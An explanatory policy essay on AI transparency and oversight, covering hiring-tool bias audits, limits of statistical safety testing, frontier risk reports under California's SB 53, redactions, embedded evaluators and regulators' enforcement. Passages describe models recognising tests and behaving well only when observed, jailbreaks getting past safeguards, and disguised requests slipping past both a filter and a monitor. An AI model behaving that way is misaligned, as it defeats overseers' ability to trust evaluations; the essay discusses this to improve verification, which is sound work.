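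The usual benchmark of 0.8 comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) and three other federal agencies adopted. Under their "four-fifths rule", enforcers generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a practice has an adverse impact on a group. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

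In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Manish Raghavan and Pauline Kim stress that the four-fifths rule has never been a legal test of discrimination. A court can find disparate impact when the ratio of selection rates is above 0.8, or decline to find it when the ratio is below. Even if the court finds disparate impact, the employer can still defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business.

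They also show why the number of applicants matters. If a firm hires three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio for women is 0.67. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio for men would be 0.67 instead. The result in the example with 700 applicants is more reliable, because a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the tool treated men and women alike.

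A job seeker who finds a ratio of 0.72 on an employer's website has learned something definite about the tool, but that ratio does not violate Local Law 144, which sets no pass mark.

The benchmark is also losing its federal backing. Ogletree Deakins (2026), a law firm, reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review. The federal personnel office has already removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The office acted after the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines conflict with Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

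None of this changes the city's formula, and Ogletree Deakins notes that Title VII would still make employers liable for unjustified disparate impacts. But the city takes its race and sex categories from employer reports that the EEOC (2026) has also proposed to end, so the city may have to write its own categories.

### What the ratio leaves out

Some applicants do not state their sex or race. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) bars auditors from using software to guess. The auditor leaves these people out of the calculation and reports how many there were. Suppose that in the example above another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool advanced 30 of them. The true ratio would be 0.84 if all 100 were women and 0.69 if all were men, so a reader cannot tell from the published 0.72 which side of the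 benchmark the tool is on.

Small groups are a related problem. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and *Null Compliance* found that employers had omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups. The exclusion is defensible because ratios for tiny groups are unreliable. In a hypothetical example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, three of 12 Asian women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.33. Two more high scorers would raise it to 0.56. But the exclusion means that the audit provides the least information about people who have the fewest others to compare their experiences with.

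Employers may also pool their data. Suppose the employer in the example shares a vendor with a larger firm, where the tool advances 400 of 1,600 men and 300 of 1,200 women. The combined rates are 500 / 2,000 = 25% for men and 354 / 1,500 = 23.6% for women. Both employers can post a ratio of 0.94, although the first employer's own ratio is 0.72. The city allows this as long as each employer contributed its data, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. Pooling helps small employers that may have too few applicants for a meaningful calculation, but it can also hide a low ratio that should worry applicants.

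The ratio also depends on the employer's cut-off score. An audit of a scoring tool uses the median as the cut-off, but an employer that interviews only the top 5% could have a much lower ratio. Raghavan and Kim add that the ratio is harsher on selective employers. Hiring 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants gives 0.75, while hiring 90% and 73% gives 0.81, even though the second gap affects far more people.

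Most importantly, the audit doesn't establish whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large sample. The federal guidelines treat validity as a separate question, which an employer can answer with data linking scores to job performance. The city requires no such data. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who remove data that contributes to a gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes the statistical tests. The result may be a fairer tool, or it may be one that passes the tests but treats people unfairly in some other way.

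Someone with the applicant records could fix most of these problems by separating the employers, using the real cut-off and comparing scores with later job performance. The only serious obstacle left would be the missing demographic data.

### Why clean tests cannot rule out a rare disaster

The failures that matter in a frontier risk report should be extremely rare, so the normal test result is that none occurred.

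Suppose a developer runs *n* trials in which a model could do something dangerous, and it never does. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the statistical rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 3 / 3,000 = 0.1% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. If customers then use the model ten million times, a 0.1% failure rate would mean about 10,000 failures. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the trials cannot show that. To lower the bound to one failure in ten million uses, the developer would need 30 million trials without a failure.

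The same 3,000 trials are strong evidence against common failures. A model that failed 1% of the time would fail 30 times on average, and would almost certainly fail at least once. Tests can therefore refute a safety claim quickly when failures are frequent.

Developers can also do better than random trials by deliberately testing dangerous situations. If a situation arises in one use out of 10,000, then 3,000 trials of it without a failure limit its contribution to the overall failure rate to 0.1% × 1 / 10,000, or one in ten million. But these trials limit only the risk from situations that the testers thought of.

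The 3 / *n* bound depends on several assumptions:

- The trials are independent. Three thousand rewordings of ten scenarios may be worth little more than ten trials.
- Test conditions match real use, including the tools and permissions the model has and the length of its tasks.
- Whoever grades the trials notices every failure.
- The model and its safeguards are the same ones that customers or staff will use.

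The second assumption is especially weak when there are attackers, because they look for inputs that cause failures. A random sample of ordinary requests would probably have missed all six universal jailbreaks that OpenAI's hired testers found in GPT-5.3-Codex.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that someone is testing it. Developers' recent system cards and work by the UK AI Security Institute describe models that sometimes write, during a test, that the situation looks like a test.

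Suppose a model recognises 90% of the 3,000 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The bound rises from 0.1% to 3 / 300 = 1%, or up to 100,000 failures in ten million uses. If the model recognises every trial, the tests give no bound on its behaviour elsewhere. The developer may not know how many trials the model recognised, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

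A model that remarks on being tested might have behaved just as well in real use. But an outsider who sees only "no failures in 3,000 trials" cannot distinguish a safe model from one that behaves safely only when observed. SB 53 does not specifically require a risk report to include the number of trials in which the model appeared to notice the test.

Bias audits largely avoid this problem because they normally use records of real hiring decisions that the tool made before anyone calculated the ratio. An employer with too little historical data may use test data instead. The city has set no quality requirements for test data, but the employer must explain where it came from. Frontier developers can also collect evidence from real use by monitoring a model inside the company or after its release, which helps with failures mild enough to survive and learn from.

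### How an outsider could challenge a risk report

Nobody can measure the frequency of a catastrophe in advance, so risk reports rely mainly on capability thresholds, expert judgement and arguments about safeguards. The science behind these is immature. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, noted the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation and recommended ways to verify developers' safety claims independently.

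#### Capability thresholds

A developer may report that a model is below a threshold because it cannot do some dangerous task, such as carrying out a complete attack on a well-defended network. An outsider can refute that claim by getting the model to do the task once. The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds 5% of the time will usually fail a single trial but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. The outsider would therefore want to know how many attempts the developer allowed, which tools the model had and how hard the developer tried to get its best performance.

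An outsider who fails to make the model do the task has shown much less than one who succeeds, since a more skilled attacker might manage it. An outsider can also accept the test score and dispute the threshold. For example, a researcher could show that novices using a model that scores below the threshold perform far better at a dangerous task than novices without it.

#### Expert judgement

Where tests are missing, companies ask experts, as OpenAI did about long-range autonomy. An outsider could give the same evidence to a second panel that the company does not employ and compare the answers. The outsider would need the original questions and each expert's separate answer, because an agreed summary can hide serious dissent.

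Waiting to see which forecast was right doesn't work well for rare events. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 10%. A year without one has a probability of 99% on the first view and 90% on the second, so it barely favours the lower estimate. Ten years without one would favour it by only about 2.6 to 1. Experts can build a track record on questions that resolve sooner, such as when a model will pass a particular test, but skill at those forecasts may not carry over to catastrophes.

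#### Structured safety arguments

A safety case, as engineers call it, is a structured argument that breaks the claim that a model is safe enough into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. An outsider can challenge it at more points than a general assurance, because one false premise or overlooked danger can undo the conclusion.

Suppose a developer argues that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a separate monitor catches 99% of those that get through, so only one in 10,000 succeeds. This calculation assumes that the monitor catches requests that got past the filter as often as it catches others. If the same disguised wording gets past both, as many as one in 100 could succeed. An outsider could test the argument by collecting requests that get past the filter and checking how many also get past the monitor, which the safeguards' separate success rates don't show.

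The EU code requires companies to state when their reasoning would stop holding. This helps outsiders test their claims, because it commits companies in advance to what would count as evidence against them. California does not require companies to include such a statement in their summaries.

### The Nimrod safety case

Safety cases have a longer history in aviation, nuclear power and rail, including a notorious failure. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

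The Nimrod had a safety case that declared it safe. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the original manufacturers had written it for several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. About 40% of the risks remained open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

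The review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the case became a "tickbox" exercise. Those who wrote it treated a long record without this disaster as proof that it would not happen, an inference the 3 / *n* bound does not support. Conditions had also changed, because the aircraft were ageing and the air force was using them more heavily.

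Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process and neglect the substance. A witness at an earlier British rail inquiry had likewise said that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The Illinois audits could repeat this failure because they need not judge the quality of a developer's framework.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable, but he recommended making them shorter and having the people who operate and maintain the equipment help write them. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove safety. Frontier developers have one advantage over the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case, because the staff who build and use a model can write its risk report themselves. But those staff may also want to release the model, which gives them a reason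 to assume it is safe.

The comparison makes frontier AI seem easier to inspect than it is. An engineer could have inspected the Nimrod and seen fuel lines next to a hot pipe, but nobody can yet inspect a frontier model and tell with the same confidence whether it would evade control.

### What a checker would need

An impact ratio is much easier to falsify than a claim that catastrophic risk is acceptably low, because it describes past decisions and anyone with the applicant records can check it. The easiest claim to falsify in a risk report is that a model cannot do a particular task, since one success disproves it. The hardest is a claim about the probability of a disaster, because years without one are compatible with very different estimates.

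| Claim | What would count against it | Raw material |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's impact ratio for women is 0.72 | A different result from the same records | Each applicant's group, score, outcome, employer and job; the real cut-off |
| The model cannot do a dangerous task | One success | The exact model version, tasks, tools, settings and full transcripts of every attempt |
| Experts consider the risk low | Independent experts disagree on the same evidence | The questions, evidence and individual answers |
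| The safeguards make the model safe enough | A false premise, a missed danger or safeguards that fail together | The full argument, safeguard logs and known failures |
| Failures are rarer than one in ten million uses | Far more failures than expected in tests or use | Every trial and incident, the sampling method and any signs of test recognition |

For frontier models, much of this material is dangerous to publish, so a checker would normally need private access. The records available to the checker should include tests that the developer ran but did not report. If a company tries ten versions of a test and describes only the three with reassuring results, every sentence in its risk report could be accurate while the report as a whole is misleading. An outsider can discover this only if the other seven results still exist, and SB 53 sets no general period for keeping them.

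## Who is allowed to read the documents?

A checker would need transcripts, failed tests and working jailbreaks, which no developer could safely publish in full. Lawmakers have therefore had to decide who reads the full document, who gets a shortened version and who gets nothing. The deployer laws take four different approaches, and for three of them some record exists of who read the documents and what those readers did with them.

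### What readers did with the deployers' documents

Canada publishes its results, and lawyers seem to have made the most use of them. When the immigration department released its analysis of the work-permit tool by age and gender, Will Tao called it "unheard of in terms of public disclosure", Kaye reports. The published assessments also cover a Transport Canada system that looks for air cargo that might contain explosives, and a police tool that sorts images of child sexual abuse. The government evidently judged that it could publish something about both without helping criminals. Publishing safely is easier when the form consists mostly of fixed choices, but readers also learn less from such a form.

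In New York City, employers that use automated hiring tools must post a summary of the tool's bias audit. Applicants can read it before they apply, but the best-documented readers are researchers. *Null Compliance* found that few employers had posted summaries and that the summaries rarely contained a poor impact ratio. An employer may take its summary down six months after it stops using the tool, so an applicant who begins to suspect discrimination a year later may find that the public evidence is gone.

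Colorado's 2024 act would have let the deployer keep the assessment unless the attorney general asked for it, and would have exempted it from open-records requests after that. Only the attorney general could have enforced the act, so a rejected applicant could not have sued under it. Nobody knows how often the attorney general would have asked for assessments, but the office would have had little reason to suspect problems in one it had never seen.

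Data protection assessments mostly stay inside the organisation, and outsiders see one when its owner publishes it or it comes out in a lawsuit. The Dutch government published its assessment of Microsoft Office and used it to negotiate. The Court of Appeal read the South Wales Police assessment and found it inadequate. Courts can usefully review these documents, but somebody has to bring a case first, often without having read the assessment. Both assessments came from public bodies, which have less freedom to keep their papers private than an employer or a bank.

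This record rarely shows affected people reading the documents. The readers were specialists, some of whom acted on behalf of the people affected. The immigration department did not choose Tao as a reader, and he did not need its permission to publish his criticisms. Specialist readers are even more necessary for frontier developers' documents, but the developers can choose who sees the most important parts.

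### What California lets a developer withhold

If a large developer's tests show that a new model gives novices real help with one step in making a dangerous pathogen, the developer can keep the full test record inside the company, because SB 53 requires only a summary of the assessment and its results in the public risk report. The law also lets the developer redact that summary where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

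The published version must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, but only as far as the reason for secrecy allows. For example, a reader might learn that the company removed two paragraphs about biological tests to protect public safety. The company must keep those paragraphs for five years, but it does not need approval for the redaction and does not have to send the state the full text. The attorney general could argue in court that a redaction was unnecessary, but would first have to suspect this from the company's description.

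A developer that wants to hide the result would find it easier to leave it out of the summary than to redact it. The duties to explain and to preserve apply only to redacted information, so a developer that redacts openly takes on more duties than one that omits the result. If the summary describes biological testing only vaguely, readers see no gap, and the redaction rule does not require the developer to keep what it omitted. The omission could still be unlawful if it made the summary materially misleading.

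A developer that keeps a model for internal use submits its summary to the state through a confidential portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page offers the same portal for incident reports. The public-records exemption covers incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports. California's constitution requires the legislature to justify such limits on public access, and the legislature found that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

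The internal-use summaries are the most restricted of the three types of document. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them. SB 53 allows the attorney general and Cal OES to share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to secrecy and security, but that clause does not mention the summaries. The act also requires yearly anonymised reports on incidents and on whistleblower reports, but not on the summaries. A warning about an unreleased model could therefore reach only a few officials at an emergency agency.

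The public may not learn much from anonymised reports either. So few companies are large frontier developers that almost any interesting detail about an incident could identify the company, and Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

### Who reads more in New York, Illinois and Brussels

New York's new office will be able to demand more documents than Cal OES can, but that alone does not give the public more to read. In Illinois, the yearly auditor will see the unredacted documents, so from 2028 someone outside the company will be able to compare them with the published versions.

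In the EU, the regulator (the AI Office) receives the full Model Report and the public gets at most a summary, so hardly anyone else can catch a flaw that the officials miss.

The two approaches partly make up for each other's weaknesses, because the same companies sell the same models in both places. A researcher in Berlin can read a risk report that a company publishes for California. The AI Office can also compare that report with the full Model Report and ask about anything the public version leaves out.

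### How much secrecy does the danger justify?

Frontier developers have a stronger reason for secrecy than most deployers. If a bad impact ratio becomes public, the employer may face embarrassment and a lawsuit, but a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone make one. OpenAI could safely publish how many universal jailbreaks its testers found in GPT-5.3-Codex, but publishing the prompts before fixing the problem would have been reckless.

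Even private sharing adds risk, since every new reader is another target for thieves. METR, which handles confidential information from several developers, disclosed two security incidents of its own (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

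Developers also keep secrets for reasons that have less to do with weapons or theft. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a voluntary study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential material that might help rival developers move faster. This could be a safety reason, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the industry should slow down, but any company would want to keep such material from its competitors. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. SB 53 did not govern this study, but it would allow redactions to protect either trade secrets or public safety.

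Outside readers have found errors in developers' documents and disagreed with their conclusions, which they could not have done if the documents had been secret. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to establish much. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

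METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with an updated version of METR's review. METR relied partly on material that the public never saw. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the updated review drew on an earlier one, for which METR had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public text and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

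The public and private versions of a later risk report gave readers different impressions of how close AI was to doubling the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

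The public sentence accurately reported the central estimate but left out how narrow the margin was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low. It also thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a possibility that matters to anyone deciding how soon stronger safeguards should be ready.

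Some critics doubt that private readers can replace public ones at all. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. The science of loss-of-control risk is young, and companies seldom make structured claims that an auditor could verify or refute. An evaluator of a frontier model therefore has to decide what the evidence means, rather than check it against settled rules as an accountant checks a balance sheet. METR's experience supports her, because it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts are especially likely to reach different conclusions from such evidence, but the redactions keep them from examining it.

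Her argument is strongest for test methods, statistics and reasoning, which developers can often publish without the dangerous details, and weaker for working attack methods. For example, a developer could publish how many experts took part in a biology trial, how it scored them and how much the model helped, while withholding the laboratory protocol.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two developers tried a compromise, giving outside evaluators privileged access and letting them publish their conclusions. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and now does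 this kind of embedded work itself, so it has an interest in the argument. But SB 53's public reports have the same limitation, since none is due before a model is deployed.

#### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. They work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), so sensitive files need not move to METR's own systems. Anthropic can require redactions, but METR may disclose that Anthropic did so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower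 rights to publish.

The right to reveal a redaction resembles SB 53's duty to describe one, except that the evaluator writes the description and has no incentive to understate what was removed. METR's November assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

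Under earlier, formally stricter terms, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redacted any part of it, but it did neither. Those reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. In November, METR had seen far more of what Anthropic wanted to protect, and Anthropic removed far more. Deeper access gives an evaluator better grounds for its conclusions, but it can also increase the share of the evidence that the public must take on trust.

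Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access when it likes, whereas the supervisors inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators, have legal powers. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

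METR has published criticisms of Anthropic in its reviews, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the company. The objection about power remains, because California law would not require Anthropic to let METR back in if the two organisations fell out.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes more limited agreements. They cover Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

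Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out many of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its own in unusual detail. The main differences are in what each assessor sees and what it can tell the public:

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; remarks by employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
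| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions and records from that run | Subject to OpenAI's redaction and delay rights |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, including their raw reasoning | One report; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

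Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to give this explanation as essential. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo may also report the refusal.

OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It will send its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it cannot publish results on internal-only models, which SB 53 already leaves out of public risk reports, so if it found a serious problem in one, it could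 tell the committee but not the public.

The right to delay publication is sensible because it gives developers time to fix the problems assessors find. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for outside assessment, which include such a delay. Software companies often get the same courtesy when a researcher reports a security hole. But a report on a dangerous flaw may then appear only after customers have started using the model, too late to influence the launch.

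Many safety researchers thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

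OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. That is a fair answer for a first attempt, but an employee with bad news about a colleague's project may not want the company to know that an assessor has asked to interview them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, five weeks before it announced these agreements, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The dispute showed how uncertain the boundary between employees and evaluators was. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides.

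OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what the three had disclosed.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company told him the reason for his dismissal was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor, and had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. They also warned that the company's communications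 about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something that OpenAI's rules did not allow. An outsider cannot settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe, and an employee who cannot tell which conversation led to a colleague losing his job has good reason to say less to the next evaluator. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing its rules for talking to evaluators, without revealing anything about the three.

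### Whom can a worried employee tell?

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees who report that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or that the act has been violated. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't need proof. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another employee who works on risk and has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

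Employees who qualify have fairly strong protections. If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can intervene before the trial and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors every quarter.

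Critics think too few people qualify for whistleblower protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports their complaint that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The act covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That description does not mention contractors, and it may exclude an engineer who trains models and happens to see an alarming test result.

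California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the risk team who report violations of SB 53 to the authorities, so "illusion" is too strong a word. But a danger can be serious without breaking any law, especially when companies write their own frameworks. An engineer outside the team who reports such a danger has the weakest protection, though they may be the first to notice it.

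The list of protected recipients also leaves out journalists and independent evaluators. Even if everything Korbak told METR had concerned catastrophic risk, telling METR would not by itself have earned him protection under these rules. The legislature could add evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements, which would let employees speak to them frankly without giving anyone a right to publish the company's secrets.

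## Do regulators have the staff and powers to check them?

A confidential report is useful only if the official who receives it can judge it and act on it. The best evidence on this for a deployer law comes from New York City. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review in which he called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 ineffective.

### What the comptroller found

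The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, the first two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Timko and Schmidt describe the method in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The comptroller's staff interviewed officials at DCWP, the city's technology office and its human rights commission, and read the procedures for handling complaints. They called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints. They also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies with published bias audits.

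DCWP had found one problem among the 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. No court has ruled on any of them, and one company could account for several. Even if half were harmless, DCWP would still have missed most of the rest.

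DCWP had the means to do better. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and could have consulted the technology office, but it didn't use the workbook or consult the office. The comptroller's staff don't specialise in hiring software, so a careful reader with a method could see at least some of the problems they found.

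The 32 companies were also the easy cases. DCWP took their names from publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had posted something. An employer that had ignored the law completely would not have been on the list.

Complaints were supposed to reveal those employers, but 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the number of calls as 12, so nine did not get through. One caller was told to complain to the accused employer. Twelve calls are too few to give a precise failure rate but enough to show that the hotline was unreliable. According to the same post, DCWP received two real complaints in two years.

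### Why so few people complained

In its reply to the comptroller, DCWP said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. In testimony on a city bill, the agency had described automated hiring as "an issue area outside the scope of the agency", reported no significant number of complaints, and promised to continue an "education-first" approach.

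The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. A rejected applicant usually gets a form letter or no answer. Employers must announce the tool in advance, and when one doesn't, applicants lose their main way of learning that they have grounds to complain. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that applicants often did not know an employer had used a tool on them. Even applicants who know see only their own rejection, and this kind of discrimination shows up only in the figures for a whole group.

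The losses multiply. Suppose an employer illegally screens 10,000 applicants. One in five learns of the tool, one in 20 of those suspects a violation, one in ten of those calls the hotline, and one call in four gets through:

10,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5 complaints

All of these rates are invented except the last, which comes from the test calls. If the city fully fixed its hotline, the total would rise to ten, but most of the loss happens before anyone picks up a phone.

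DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, staff training, proper tracking of complaints, help from the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It also promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had identified. The city will therefore handle complaints better but may still not learn about most violations, even though the law has always allowed DCWP to investigate on its own initiative.

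The law had some effect despite weak enforcement. Columbia News Service found that some employers had stopped using automated tools. Those were probably the more cautious employers, though, and an enforcement agency is needed mainly for the less cautious ones.

### What changed in 2026

DCWP has become stronger since the audit. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded its budget and staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the agency's Research and Analytics Division, which it now has for investigations that depend on data. The commissioner can issue subpoenas. WilmerHale, which advises companies that DCWP might investigate, tells its clients to inventory their automated hiring tools.

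DCWP has to balance hiring tools against other priorities, and its recent initiatives also cover personalised prices, hidden fees, hard-to-cancel subscriptions and customer-service chatbots. In autumn 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. These steps make better enforcement likely, but they depended on a new mayor and a new commissioner, whose successors could reverse them.

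### California's two supervisors

SB 53 divides supervision between Cal OES, which receives incident reports and internal-use summaries, and the attorney general, who can sue. Cal OES is mainly a disaster agency. It coordinates emergency response, distributes grants and is rebuilding the state's emergency-call network. It runs the AI reporting portal from its cybersecurity centre.

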